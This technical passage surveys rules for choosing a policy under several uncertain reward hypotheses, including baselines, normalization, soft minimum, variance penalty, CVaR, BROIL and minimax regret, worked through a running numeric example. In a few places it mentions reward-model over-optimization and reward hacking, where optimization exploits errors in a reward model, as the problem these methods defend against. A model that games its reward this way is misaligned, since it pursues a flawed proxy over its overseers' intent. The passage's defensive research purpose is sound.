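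The feature counts from training worked best in a preliminary test on the simpler versions of Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

For a language model, an obvious reference is what an existing policy would write. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes earlier systems that subtracted the reward of a reference answer, which either a person wrote or the starting model generated. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, extend the idea to a set of reward models. Leaving aside the KL penalty, their policy maximizes

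minᵢ [ Vᵢ(π) − Vᵢ(π_base) ],

where π_base is the baseline policy. Both policies answer the same prompts, so each model's C(x) cancels.

The choice of baseline strongly affects the result. The baseline scores zero under every hypothesis, so another policy can beat it only by doing better under all of them. In the running example, each of the three policies wins when it serves as the baseline. Measured against A, C scores −3, −2 and 2. A weaker baseline leaves more room for improvement. Against a policy worth 3, 3 and 0, C wins because it is at least 2 points better under every hypothesis. Fisch and colleagues warn that too rich a set of reward models keeps the policy almost identical to the baseline because, whatever the departure, some model in the set may penalize it.

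With a shared reference answer, the difference between an answer's score and the reference's also corresponds to the probability that the answer beats the reference. The minimum across models is then the most pessimistic prediction about the same comparison. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) use refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they use the 85th percentile of the scores of 64 answers sampled from the starting model.

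Wang and colleagues then replace the reward with the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference, so further gains above the reference add little. Suppose two answers would beat the reference with probabilities of 99% and 99.9%. With a KL coefficient of 1, optimizing the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by about 10, while optimizing the transformed reward multiplies them by only 1.01. They note that any nonlinear transformation of the reward depends on C(x), so the reference has to be set before the reward is transformed.

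The reference can also be an average. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train several policies on separate parts of a comparison dataset. Each policy implies a reward equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under that policy to its probability under the starting model. They subtract from each implied reward its average over answers to the same prompt in the other parts of the data, then take the minimum of the results. They assume that the true reward averages zero over the dataset's answers to each prompt. This loses no generality for comparisons within a prompt, because adding the same constant to every answer's reward doesn't change them. But estimating the average requires other answers to the same prompt.

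Centering each prompt's scores can discard useful information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled answers to many prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores, as a developer might when selecting training data. On HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4, selecting by raw score gave average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 across six reward models, compared with 2.83 for random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated reference answers to the same prompt. This lowered the selected answers' average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six models, even though the ranking within each prompt stayed the same. The size of the drop also depended on which model wrote the reference answers.

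So the per-prompt constants that training happened to produce contained some information about which prompts had good answers. Losing that information matters less when a policy must answer every prompt and only its choice among answers to the same prompt counts. Developers who have ratings can use them to set the constants. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter reward models to match each prompt's average rating, and the answers these models selected were rated 0.12 points higher than those selected by models trained without that target.

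### Setting a common unit

Subtracting a reference doesn't give the reward functions a common scale, so R3 could still count four times as much as it should. A common fix is to standardize each reward function by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a coding model compares its own attempts at a task, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into scores. These scores have no shared scale across tasks, so the method standardizes them within each group of attempts that had the same outcome. Standardizing puts two attempts about the same distance apart whether their original scores differed by 0.1 or by 10, so it assumes that the differences in every group matter equally.

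The mean and standard deviation also depend on which states and actions they are measured over. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) optimizes a policy against the worst reward function among all those with a given correlation to a proxy. It assumes that all these functions have the same mean M and standard deviation V over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. The values of M and V don't affect the chosen policy, because they shift and scale every policy's worst-case value in the same way.

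This normalization doesn't restrict rewards in places the reference policy never visits, even though a cautious policy depends most on the scale of rewards there. If the reference policy visits only dirt and grass, two reward functions can both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on those, while one gives lava −1 and the other gives it −1,000.

Range normalization instead sets the value of the worst available policy to 0 and the best to 1 under each hypothesis. In the running example, policy A becomes (1, 1, 0), B becomes (0, 0, 1) and C becomes (0.5, 0.6, 0.5). The mean still chooses A, and both maximin and minimax regret choose C. No shift or positive rescaling of R3 can change these results.

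But adding a policy that nobody would choose can change them. Suppose a fourth policy is worth 4, 4 and −36. It widens R3's range from 4 to 40, so A's normalized value under R3 rises from 0 to 0.9. Maximin and minimax regret both switch from C to A, even though the three original policies are unchanged.

Irrelevant alternatives can change the result under every method of this kind, including all five that Armstrong compares in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. Those five scale utility functions using their range, variance and other statistics across an agent's policies. None was clearly better in every respect, but range normalization had the best formal properties. For example, adding an exact copy of an existing policy leaves the range unchanged but usually changes the variance.

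Calibration gives scores a meaning that doesn't depend on which policies are available. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, map the scores of different reward models and language-model judges to a common scale, using data held out from training and testing. If equal gaps in a judge's raw scores don't represent equal gaps in quality, they recommend isotonic calibration, which fits a nondecreasing curve from the raw scores to a common target, such as the probability that an answer is correct. Converting scores to ranks isn't enough, because ranks discard the size of the differences.

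This approach needs a trustworthy target, and the fitted curve must stay accurate for the answers an optimized policy produces. One curve per judge also can't remove constants that vary from prompt to prompt. A judge may be calibrated overall but still score answers to legal questions too high and answers to medical questions too low.

### How much each hypothesis's stakes should count

Philosophers face the same problem when they are unsure which moral theory is right. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider a choice that would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population. Making this choice is wrong under average utilitarianism and refusing it is wrong under total utilitarianism, but neither theory provides a unit for comparing how wrong the two mistakes would be. The paper tentatively favors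 scaling the theories to have the same variance, on the grounds that this best gives each one "equal say".

They also show that normalizing separately within each decision can produce cycles, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A. They prefer to set the scale once, across all the decisions an agent might face. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies variance normalization to agents that make a series of decisions, where the choice of variance is no longer obvious. It uses the expected variance of each theory's action values across time steps, and also contains a case in which an irrelevant alternative changes the choice.

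Rescaling reward functions to equal variance gives them equal influence, which suits reward functions that belong to different people. But guesses about one true reward function may differ in how much is at stake, so guesses that already share a unit should keep it. For example, a designer who states limits on the penalties for grass and lava uses the same unit in all her hypotheses. Rescaling those hypotheses would give one in which lava is catastrophic no more weight than one in which it is a nuisance.

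Reward models trained on comparisons also have a unit, but it measures how consistently annotators choose. A typo that every annotator notices can therefore produce a larger gap in scores than a dangerous medical error that half of them miss. Fisch and colleagues note that if annotators always prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry model makes the gap infinite, however little the difference matters.

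A person can instead set the unit by naming something that should have the same value under every hypothesis. One reply to Armstrong's post suggests giving a dollar the same value under every theory. A theory in which money matters little would then have to be scaled up enormously, so a later reply proposes using a broad basket of resources. In a grid world, a designer could fix the penalty for one step on dirt and express every other weight as a multiple of it. She still has to judge whether that step is equally bad under every hypothesis, because she can't determine this from any statistic of the reward functions.

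## Choosing between the mean, the minimum and the rules in between

Once the reward functions share a zero and a unit, a designer can choose a rule for combining their values into one score. These values are usually a policy's expected returns in planning problems, or the scores that several reward models give to one answer in language model training, but the formulas are the same. The examples below use the three policies from earlier. Under three equally likely hypotheses, A is worth (10, 9, 0), B is worth (4, 4, 4) and C is worth (7, 7, 2).

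### The mean

The mean multiplies each value rᵢ by the probability pᵢ of its hypothesis and adds the results: Σ pᵢrᵢ. A scores 6.33, C 5.33 and B 4, so the mean picks A, which achieves nothing if R3 is true. If R1 and R2 split the remaining probability equally, the mean picks A until R3's probability rises from 33% to about 56%.

The mean has no setting for caution that a designer could get wrong, and it weights each hypothesis by its probability. Stuart Armstrong (2021) defends the mean more generally in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, arguing that anyone who prefers a minimum over several utility functions must have a reason to expect it to work better. That reason is information about what could go wrong and how bad it would be, so the designer can build it into the utility functions and then average them. For example, a designer who wants the minimum because lava might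 destroy the robot could instead give lava a huge penalty under some hypotheses. Using the mean would then keep the robot off lava in most cases but still let it cross when every other route was worse.

A commenter on Armstrong's post objects that averaging fails against an opponent. Suppose an enemy has a limited number of landmines and places them where a vehicle is most likely to hit one. The driver cannot predict the placement, so has no sensible probabilities to average over. The driver has to plan for the worst placement, and may do best by choosing a route at random.

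Optimization finds the errors in a reward model, so the effect is similar to someone having planted them. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), a reply to earlier posts by Armstrong, also doubts that averaging is enough. It withdraws even its author's earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning fully corrects the mildest version of the problem, in which selection favors options that scored well by luck.

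### The minimum

Under the minimum, B scores 4, C scores 2 and A scores 0, so maximin picks B. Maximin needs no probabilities, and it guarantees that the policy does at least as well as its score if the true reward function is in the set.

But the minimum ignores everything above the lowest value, so a policy worth (100, 100, 3.9) would lose to B. A hypothesis with a probability of one in a million also counts as much as one that is almost certain, and a single faulty reward model can decide every choice. Armstrong gives an extreme case in which some goods are merely valuable and others are possibly necessary. If one of the possibly necessary goods has already fallen below its threshold, an agent that maximizes the minimum will give up almost everything valuable for a tiny chance of restoring it.

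When a developer takes the minimum over an ensemble, the penalty for disagreement also depends on the number of models. Suppose the models' scores for an answer are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. On average, the lowest of three scores is 0.85s below the mean, the lowest of five is 1.16s below and the lowest of ten is 1.54s below. Training more models therefore increases the penalty, even if the developer only wanted a better estimate.

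Hahami and colleagues consider the minimum suitable when the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong in some direction. Coste and colleagues introduced the minimum for reward model ensembles, calling it worst-case optimization, and Barla and colleagues chose it for their 2026 method.

### The soft minimum

The soft minimum lies between the mean and the minimum, and a positive number τ sets how close it is to each:

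soft minimum = −τ log Σ pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/τ)

The exponential makes low values count for more, and the logarithm converts the result back to the unit of the rewards. For policy C at τ = 5, the three exponentials are exp(−1.4), exp(−1.4) and exp(−0.4). Their average is 0.388, and −5 times its natural logarithm gives a soft minimum of 4.74. Each cell in this table shows the average of the exponentials and then the soft minimum.

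| τ | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.0067 + 0.0111 + 1)/3 → 2.16 | (3 × 0.1353)/3 → 4.00 | (0.0302 + 0.0302 + 0.3679)/3 → 3.89 | B |
| 5 | (0.1353 + 0.1653 + 1)/3 → 4.18 | (3 × 0.4493)/3 → 4.00 | (0.2466 + 0.2466 + 0.6703)/3 → 4.74 | C |
| 20 | (0.6065 + 0.6376 + 1)/3 → 5.81 | (3 × 0.8187)/3 → 4.00 | (0.7047 + 0.7047 + 0.9048)/3 → 5.19 | A |

The choice switches from B to C at a τ of about 2.2, and from C to A at about 8. C, the compromise policy, never ranks first under the mean or the minimum.

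Unlike the minimum, the soft minimum depends on how likely a bad hypothesis is. If a policy has value r under a hypothesis with probability p, its soft minimum is at most r + τ log(1/p). R3 has probability 1/3 and gives A a value of 0, so at τ = 1 the soft minimum of A cannot exceed 1.1, however good A is under R1 and R2. If R3 had a probability of one in a million, the limit would be 13.8. Raising a policy's value under any hypothesis also raises its soft minimum, even if only slightly.

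The drawback is that someone has to choose τ, which has the same units as the rewards. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, τ must also be multiplied by 10 to keep the choices the same.

Armstrong proposed a soft minimum for a related purpose in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018). He imagines an agent with 1,000 units of effort to divide among 1,005 things that people might care about. Five of them certainly matter, and so do 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100. Each extra unit of effort on the same thing achieves less, and some of the uncertain things, which he calls "stiff", need 40 times as much effort as the rest.

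An agent that maximizes the average of the five known goods spends 200 units on each and ignores everything else. An agent that maximizes the expected average of all 105 goods that matter spends something on the uncertain ones but almost nothing on the stiff ones. Armstrong prefers a third objective, the expected value of the lowest of the 105. When 40 goods are stiff, the chance that none of them matters is below 2%, so the agent has to look after nearly all 1,005 goods. He adds that a soft minimum would also work and allow less conservative trade-offs.

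In this proposal, the agent takes the minimum over the goods within each hypothesis but still takes the mean across hypotheses. This protects people from losing one of the things they care about, but it doesn't protect against wrong probabilities for the hypotheses.

In a discussion of *Very different very adequate outcomes*, Armstrong also suggests a smooth minimum for combining one person's conflicting preferences. Maximizing one preference tends to push the others to extremes, and he wants each to keep some influence. A commenter asks why giving a preference a weight of 5% should be much safer than giving it none, and Armstrong concedes that his answer is still vague.

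### The soft minimum as a game against an adversary

The soft minimum's formula may look arbitrary, but Hahami and colleagues derive it from a game. The designer believes that the hypotheses have probabilities p. An adversary replaces them with other probabilities q to make the policy's average value as low as possible, but has to pay τ times the KL divergence of q from p. The policy's score is the lowest total the adversary can achieve:

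min over q of [ Σ qᵢrᵢ + τ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) ]

The solution takes four steps:

1. At the adversary's best choice, moving a little probability from one hypothesis to another gains nothing. Therefore rᵢ + τ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) is the same for every hypothesis.
2. It follows that qᵢ = pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/τ)/Z, where Z = Σ pⱼ exp(−rⱼ/τ) makes the new probabilities sum to one.
3. Taking logarithms gives log(qᵢ/pᵢ) = −rᵢ/τ − log Z, so the adversary pays −Σ qᵢrᵢ − τ log Z.
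4. Adding the average value Σ qᵢrᵢ to this payment leaves −τ log Z, which is the soft minimum.

For policy A at τ = 5, the adversary changes the probabilities from one third each to 10%, 13% and 77%. This lowers A's average value from 6.33 to 2.18, and the adversary incurs a penalty of 1.99 for the change. The average and the penalty add up to 4.18 when computed from unrounded figures. The adversary cannot lower B's average, which is 4 under any reweighting.

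The game also explains the two extremes. As τ grows, the penalty for moving away from p increases, so q returns to p and the score approaches the mean. As τ approaches zero, the penalty vanishes, so the adversary puts all the probability on the worst hypothesis and the score approaches the minimum. The score exceeds the minimum by at most τ log(1/p_w), where p_w is the probability of the worst hypothesis under p, and this bound goes to zero with τ.

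The caution comes entirely from the adversary. Hahami and colleagues also derive a rule without an adversary. They treat exp(r/τ) as proportional to the probability that an answer is optimal and average that probability over the possible rewards. The resulting score, τ log Σ pᵢ exp(rᵢ/τ), is never below the mean. At τ = 5 it is 7.86 for A, so uncertainty raises A's score. A designer who wants the cautious rule therefore needs a reason to distrust the probabilities.

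### Keeping τ apart from the KL coefficient

Two KL divergences appear in the same training objective. The first, with coefficient β, limits how far the policy's answers move from those of the reference model. The second, with coefficient τ, penalizes the adversary for moving the probabilities of the reward hypotheses away from the designer's beliefs. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set the two coefficients equal and write both as β, but they note that the coefficients have different roles and that τ could be any multiple of β.

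Setting them equal can make training much more cautious than a developer intends. With β = 0.1 and five equally likely reward models, the soft minimum is at most 0.1 × log 5 ≈ 0.16 above the lowest score. If the models typically disagree by a point or more, the soft minimum is almost the same as the plain minimum.

It also links two decisions that a developer may want to make separately. Lowering β to let the policy move further from the reference model automatically increases caution about the rewards. This is partly reasonable, because a policy that moves further is more likely to reach answers that the reward models misjudge. But the right τ depends on how wrong the reward models could be, which can't be inferred from β.

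### The variance penalty

The variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance across hypotheses from the mean:

score = mean − λ × variance

Coste and colleagues call this uncertainty-weighted optimization. It discourages answers on which the reward models disagree, because one model may be overrating them. In the running example the variances are 20.2 for A, 0 for B and 5.6 for C.

| λ | A | B | C | Choice |
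|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.32 | 4.00 | 5.06 | A |
| 0.1 | 4.31 | 4.00 | 4.78 | C |
| 0.5 | −3.78 | 4.00 | 2.56 | B |

These variances are the sum of squared deviations divided by three, which is correct if the three hypotheses are the whole set. Researchers who treat an ensemble as a sample of possible reward models divide by one less than the number of members. Dividing by two here would raise the variances by half and change the choice at λ = 0.05 from A to C, so a value of λ taken from a paper is hard to interpret without the paper's variance formula.

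The penalty is an approximation to the soft minimum. Expanding the soft minimum in powers of 1/τ gives

mean − variance/(2τ) + (third central moment)/(6τ²) − …

If the rewards follow a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero, so the soft minimum is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ). Hahami and colleagues suggest that the penalty works in practice because the scores of real ensembles are fairly symmetric with a single peak.

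For other distributions the two agree only when τ is large compared with the spread of the values:

| τ | λ = 1/(2τ) | A, soft minimum | A, variance penalty | C, soft minimum | C, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.025 | 5.81 | 5.83 | 5.19 | 5.19 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 4.18 | 4.31 | 4.74 | 4.78 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.16 | 1.28 | 3.89 | 3.94 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.10 | −3.78 | 3.09 | 2.56 |

The variance also doesn't distinguish unusually good results from unusually bad ones. A policy worth (10, 4, 4) and one worth (2, 8, 8) both have a mean of 6 and a variance of 8, so they get the same score under the variance penalty. The soft minimum at τ = 5 gives 5.33 to the first, which might do unusually well, and 5.14 to the second, which might do unusually badly.

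Small ensembles also make the penalty noisy. With five models, the penalty has the same 71% relative error as the variance estimate. If the true variance is 1 and λ is 5, as it is when τ = β = 0.1, the penalty should be 5 points but will typically be off by about 3.5.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles. Calculating the soft minimum directly from a few sampled scores tends to give too high a value, and when τ is small one low score can dominate the result. Both problems are worst at small τ, but the variance penalty is also unreliable there if the scores aren't normally distributed. The recommendation is most convincing for a Bayesian last layer, where the rewards are normally distributed.

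Neither formula can correct an error that all the reward models share, because, as Afrin and Shihab prove, the scores alone cannot reveal it.

### Two faults of the variance penalty

At λ = 0.5, the variance penalty gives A a score of −3.78, although A is worth at least 0 under all three hypotheses and no reweighting of them could produce an average below 0. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same fault with ten reward models, of which eight rate a suspect answer highly and two flag it. With a strong enough penalty, the answer's score falls below the lowest of the ten. A score this low could be justified if the ten scores were samples from a normal distribution, which always extends below the lowest sample, but not if they are the only possibilities.

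The other fault is more serious, because it can make an agent reject a policy that is better under some hypotheses and worse under none. Suppose a fourth policy, D, is worth (10, 4, 4). D matches B under R2 and R3 and is 6 points better under R1, so nobody who accepts these hypotheses should prefer B. But D has a mean of 6 and a variance of 8, so at λ = 0.5 it scores 2, while B scores 4. The soft minimum with the matching τ of 1 gives D 4.40 and ranks it above B.

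Raising a policy's value under one reward function lowers its penalized score once that value exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ), which is 1 point at λ = 0.5. If we start from B and raise its value under R1, the penalized score rises until that value reaches 5.5, then falls. Once the value passes 7, the penalized score is lower than B's original score.

Economists know this problem from investment, where subtracting a multiple of the variance can make an investor reject a portfolio that never pays less than the alternative and sometimes pays more. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2009), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, regard mean-variance preferences as economically meaningless wherever this happens, and replace them with the closest rule that never penalizes an improvement. In effect, the new rule ignores the part of a gain above a cap. For D at λ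 = 0.5, it would count the value under R1 as 5.5 instead of 10, which gives D a score of 4.25 and puts it ahead of B.

These faults matter less when λ is small. D outranks B when λ is below 0.25. A developer can also check for them by looking for answers whose penalized score is below every model's score, or that rank below an answer no model scores higher.

### Averaging over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over a chosen worst fraction of the hypotheses. It equals the mean when the fraction is 100% and the minimum when the fraction is no larger than the probability of the worst hypothesis.

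In the running example, the worst 60% for policy C consists of all of R3, which has probability 33.3%, and 26.7% from the hypotheses under which C is worth 7. C's average over that 60% is (0.333 × 2 + 0.267 × 7)/0.6 = 4.22. A and B both average 4 over their worst 60%, so C wins. If we average over the worst half instead, B wins with 4, ahead of C with 3.67 and A with 3. If we average over the worst 80%, A wins.

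CVaR can also be described as a game in which the adversary can reweight the hypotheses but cannot multiply any probability by more than one divided by the chosen fraction. With a fraction of 60%, the adversary can raise R3's probability from 33.3% to at most 55.6%. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this equivalence to protect a policy against errors in a model of its environment, with the adversary reweighting sequences of events rather than reward functions. The soft minimum replaces the cap with a penalty for changing the probabilities, and a designer could limit the adversary in many other ways.

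Value at risk, an older measure, uses only the value at the edge of the worst fraction of cases. It does not depend on how bad things get beyond that point, so a small loss and a catastrophe in the worst 1% of cases can produce the same value. Finding the policy with the best value at risk is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

CVaR is much easier to optimize because of a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. Let X be the policy's value under a random hypothesis and let 1 − α be the worst fraction, so that α = 0.99 means the worst 1%. Then

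CVaR = max over c of [ c − E[max(c − X, 0)]/(1 − α) ]

Here c is a cutoff, and the formula subtracts the average shortfall below it, divided by the fraction of worst cases being averaged. For C and the worst 60%, a cutoff of 7 gives 7 − (5/3)/0.6 = 4.22, the same as before. As a function of c, the expression in brackets is a series of straight segments that meet at the policy's values, so a program only has to try those values as cutoffs.

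CVaR also handles extreme losses better than the soft minimum. If losses follow a gamma distribution with scale θ, which has a long tail, the soft minimum is minus infinity whenever τ is θ or less, but CVaR stays finite. Hahami and colleagues recommend CVaR for distributions with such heavy tails.

But CVaR ignores everything outside the worst fraction. If the fraction is one third, B and D both score 4, even though D is better under R1.

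### Combining the mean with CVaR

Adding some of the mean fixes this. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, call their method BROIL and maximize

λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR

BROIL's λ is a different parameter from the λ in the variance penalty, and a larger value means less caution instead of more. Setting λ = 1 gives the plain mean, and λ = 0 gives pure CVaR. In the running example, if the worst fraction is one third, CVaR equals the minimum. BROIL then picks B when λ is below 0.6, C when λ is between 0.6 and 0.67, and A when λ is higher.

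Brown and colleagues argue that the right amount of caution depends on the task. A self-driving car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, while a vacuuming robot that encounters an unfamiliar floor pattern risks much less by carrying on. Even for the car, considering only unlikely disasters can produce absurd behavior, such as never merging onto a busy highway.

For problems with a finite number of states and known dynamics, BROIL finds the best policy by linear programming, a standard and fast way to maximize a linear objective under linear constraints. It doesn't search over policies directly. Its main variables are the visit counts u(s, a), which record how often a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. A policy's value under hypothesis Rᵢ is the sum of u(s, a) × Rᵢ(s, a) over all states and actions, written Rᵢ·u below, and this is linear in u.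 The program is:

- Maximize λ Σ pᵢ(Rᵢ·u) + (1 − λ)(c − Σ pᵢzᵢ/(1 − α)) by choosing u, the cutoff c and the shortfalls zᵢ.
- Each shortfall must satisfy zᵢ ≥ c − Rᵢ·u and zᵢ ≥ 0.
- No visit count can be negative, and the total for each state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the expected arrivals from other visits.

The probability of taking action a in state s is then u(s, a) divided by the total for that state. Once they had the distribution over reward functions, Brown and colleagues solved a 60 × 60 grid (3,600 states) in about two minutes on a laptop. The same approach can optimize a soft minimum, though the problem is then convex rather than linear. It can also maximize the policy's margin over a human demonstrator, which is a form of regret.

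They tested BROIL on a standard problem about replacing machine parts. A machine passes through four stages of aging, and at each stage the operator can replace its parts or do nothing. Replacement has a high, normally distributed cost. The cost of doing nothing follows a gamma distribution with a low average, but its tail gets longer as the machine ages. They sampled 2,000 reward functions from these distributions and set α to 0.99, so CVaR was the average over the worst 20.

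With λ = 1, the best policy never replaced anything, because doing nothing was cheaper on average. With λ = 0, it always replaced the parts at the fourth stage and sometimes replaced them at the second and third. Intermediate values of λ gave policies in between, which did much better in the worst cases with only a small loss in average return.

Choosing at random between neglect and replacement can help because they are expensive under different hypotheses, and a mixture incurs only part of either cost in expectation. Randomizing can also raise the soft minimum. An agent that follows B or C with equal probability has expected values of (5.5, 5.5, 3), and its soft minimum at τ = 2 is 4.29, higher than that of B or C alone.

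The experiment shows that BROIL makes the trade-off it is designed to make. It doesn't test whether the policies would do well if the assumed cost distributions were wrong, because the researchers drew the reward functions from those same distributions. The worst 20 of 2,000 samples also give only a rough estimate of a long tail.

Linear programming doesn't work for problems with continuous states or unknown dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to these problems by improving a policy in small steps. At each step, the algorithm runs the current policy, scores the runs under every reward hypothesis and tries each resulting value as the cutoff to find the best one. For the CVaR part, it then adjusts the policy to do better under the hypotheses that score at or below the cutoff. Scoring takes more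 computation than usual but requires no extra runs.

Training in small steps makes the rules easy to compare, because each one amounts to putting a weight on every hypothesis. For policy A, the weights are:

| Rule | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| CVaR, worst 60% | 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Soft minimum, τ = 5 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
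| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | −0.89 | −0.56 | 2.44 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

BROIL's weights mix those for the mean and CVaR. With the minimum, training optimizes only R3 until another hypothesis becomes the worst. With the variance penalty at λ = 0.5, the weights on R1 and R2 are negative, so training would make A worse under both even when that did not improve it under R3.

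## Minimizing regret instead of raising the lowest value

The rules so far judge a policy by its value under each hypothesis. Minimax regret judges it by how much better another policy would have done. Let Vᵢ* be the highest value that any available policy achieves under hypothesis Rᵢ. With the regret under each hypothesis in brackets,

maximum regret of π = maxᵢ [ Vᵢ* − Vᵢ(π) ]

minimax regret = min over π of maxᵢ [ Vᵢ* − Vᵢ(π) ]

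In the running example the best values are 10 under R1, 9 under R2 and 4 under R3, which gives these regrets:

| Policy | Regret under R1 | Regret under R2 | Regret under R3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Minimizing the largest regret selects C, although C isn't the best policy under any hypothesis. As Regan and Boutilier (2009) point out in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, a policy's largest regret limits how much better any other policy could have done. If the true reward function is in the set, no policy would have done more than 3 points better than C. Maximin instead selects B, which is guaranteed to be worth at least 4 points, while C may be worth only 2.

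Randomizing lowers the worst regret further. An agent that follows A with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.8 has expected values of (7.6, 7.4, 1.6) and regrets of 2.4, 1.6 and 2.4. No mixture has a lower worst regret. If R1 has probability 0.4 and R3 has probability 0.6, each of the three policies has an average regret of 2.4, so every mixture does too, and a mixture's largest regret can't be below its average. But the 2.4 is an expectation, and an agent that draws A has a regret of 4 if R3 is true.

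Minimizing the average regret instead of the largest is equivalent to maximizing the mean value. A policy's average regret is the average of the best values minus the policy's mean value, and the average of the best values is the same for every policy.

### When every policy does badly

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, consider infrastructure planners who include one disaster scenario in which every plan does badly. Suppose we add a similar fourth hypothesis, R4, under which A is worth −50, B −50.1 and C −50.2. Each policy's lowest value is now its value under R4, so maximin picks A by a margin of 0.1 and no longer protects against R3. The regrets under R4 are only 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so the largest regrets are still 4, 6 and 3, and minimax regret still picks C.

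Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs drawn independently between 0 and 1. Minimizing the highest cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimizing the largest regret gave 0.329. Always choosing the option with the lowest mean cost would give 0.325, so minimizing regret removes about four fifths of the worst-case rule's excess cost. Real reward hypotheses are not independent random numbers, so the gain may not be the same size for them.

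A drawback of minimizing regret is that it counts a missed gain as heavily as a loss of the same size. Suppose an unfamiliar object is either lava, worth −100, or gold, worth +100, and going around it is worth 0. A maximin robot goes around it. Under minimax regret the two options tie, because driving onto lava and missing the gold both have a regret of 100. If the gold is worth 150, a robot that has to make one fixed choice drives onto the object. This removes the excessive caution that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw in their worst-case robot. But a designer who thinks that destroying the robot is far worse than missing some gold has to make the lava penalty large enough to reflect that, because minimax regret adds no extra caution.

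### Computing the policy

For a finite set of hypotheses in a problem with known dynamics, the computation has two steps:

1. Solve an ordinary planning problem for each hypothesis and record its best value Vᵢ*.
2. Solve one linear program. Choose the visit counts u and a number δ so that δ is as small as possible and Vᵢ* − Rᵢ·u ≤ δ for every hypothesis.

The visit counts must also satisfy the same constraints as in BROIL's linear program. In the running example, the variables reduce to the probabilities a, b and c of following the three policies, and the constraints are 6b + 3c ≤ δ, 5b + 2c ≤ δ and 4a + 2c ≤ δ.

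Maximin stays easy when the set of reward functions is a polytope. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning with uncertain models, notes that efficient algorithms exist for finding the worst reward function. For regret, the adversary has to choose both a reward function r and the rival policy that does best under it. If f and g are the visit counts of the agent's policy and the rival policy, the adversary maximizes r·g − r·f, and the first term multiplies one unknown by another.

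Regan and Boutilier solve this by constraint generation, which builds up a short list of reward functions that matter:

1. Start with any list of reward functions, each with its best policy. The list can be empty.
2. Solve the master program, a linear program that finds the policy f with the smallest maximum regret against the listed reward functions only.
3. Solve the adversary's program, which searches the whole polytope for the reward function and rival policy that give f the most regret.
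4. If the adversary's regret equals the master program's, stop. Otherwise add the adversary's reward function to the list and return to step 2.

The master program's regret is a lower bound on the minimax regret, because the program leaves out most of the polytope. The adversary's value is the maximum regret of f, so it is at least the minimax regret. When the two values are equal, f is optimal.

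The same loop works on the running example. With only R1 on the list, the master program picks A, which has no regret under R1. The adversary then adds R3, where A's regret is 4. With R1 and R3 listed, the master program reaches a maximum regret of 2.4, the adversary finds nothing worse, and the loop stops without listing R2. More generally, Anderson and Zachary prove that, under mild conditions, at most n + 1 scenarios determine a minimax choice with n continuous variables. This saves computation, but it also means the answer can depend on a few hypotheses that someone chose to include.

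Solving the adversary's program takes most of the time. It's a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each state and action, indicating whether the rival policy takes that action in that state. In tests on random problems, the solution time grew faster than the number of states, and exact solutions were feasible only for small problems. Letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values turns it into a linear program, which is faster to solve and has an average error in minimax regret well under 10%. However, the linear program can miss the worst reward function, so the computed regret may be too low to serve as a guaranteed upper bound.

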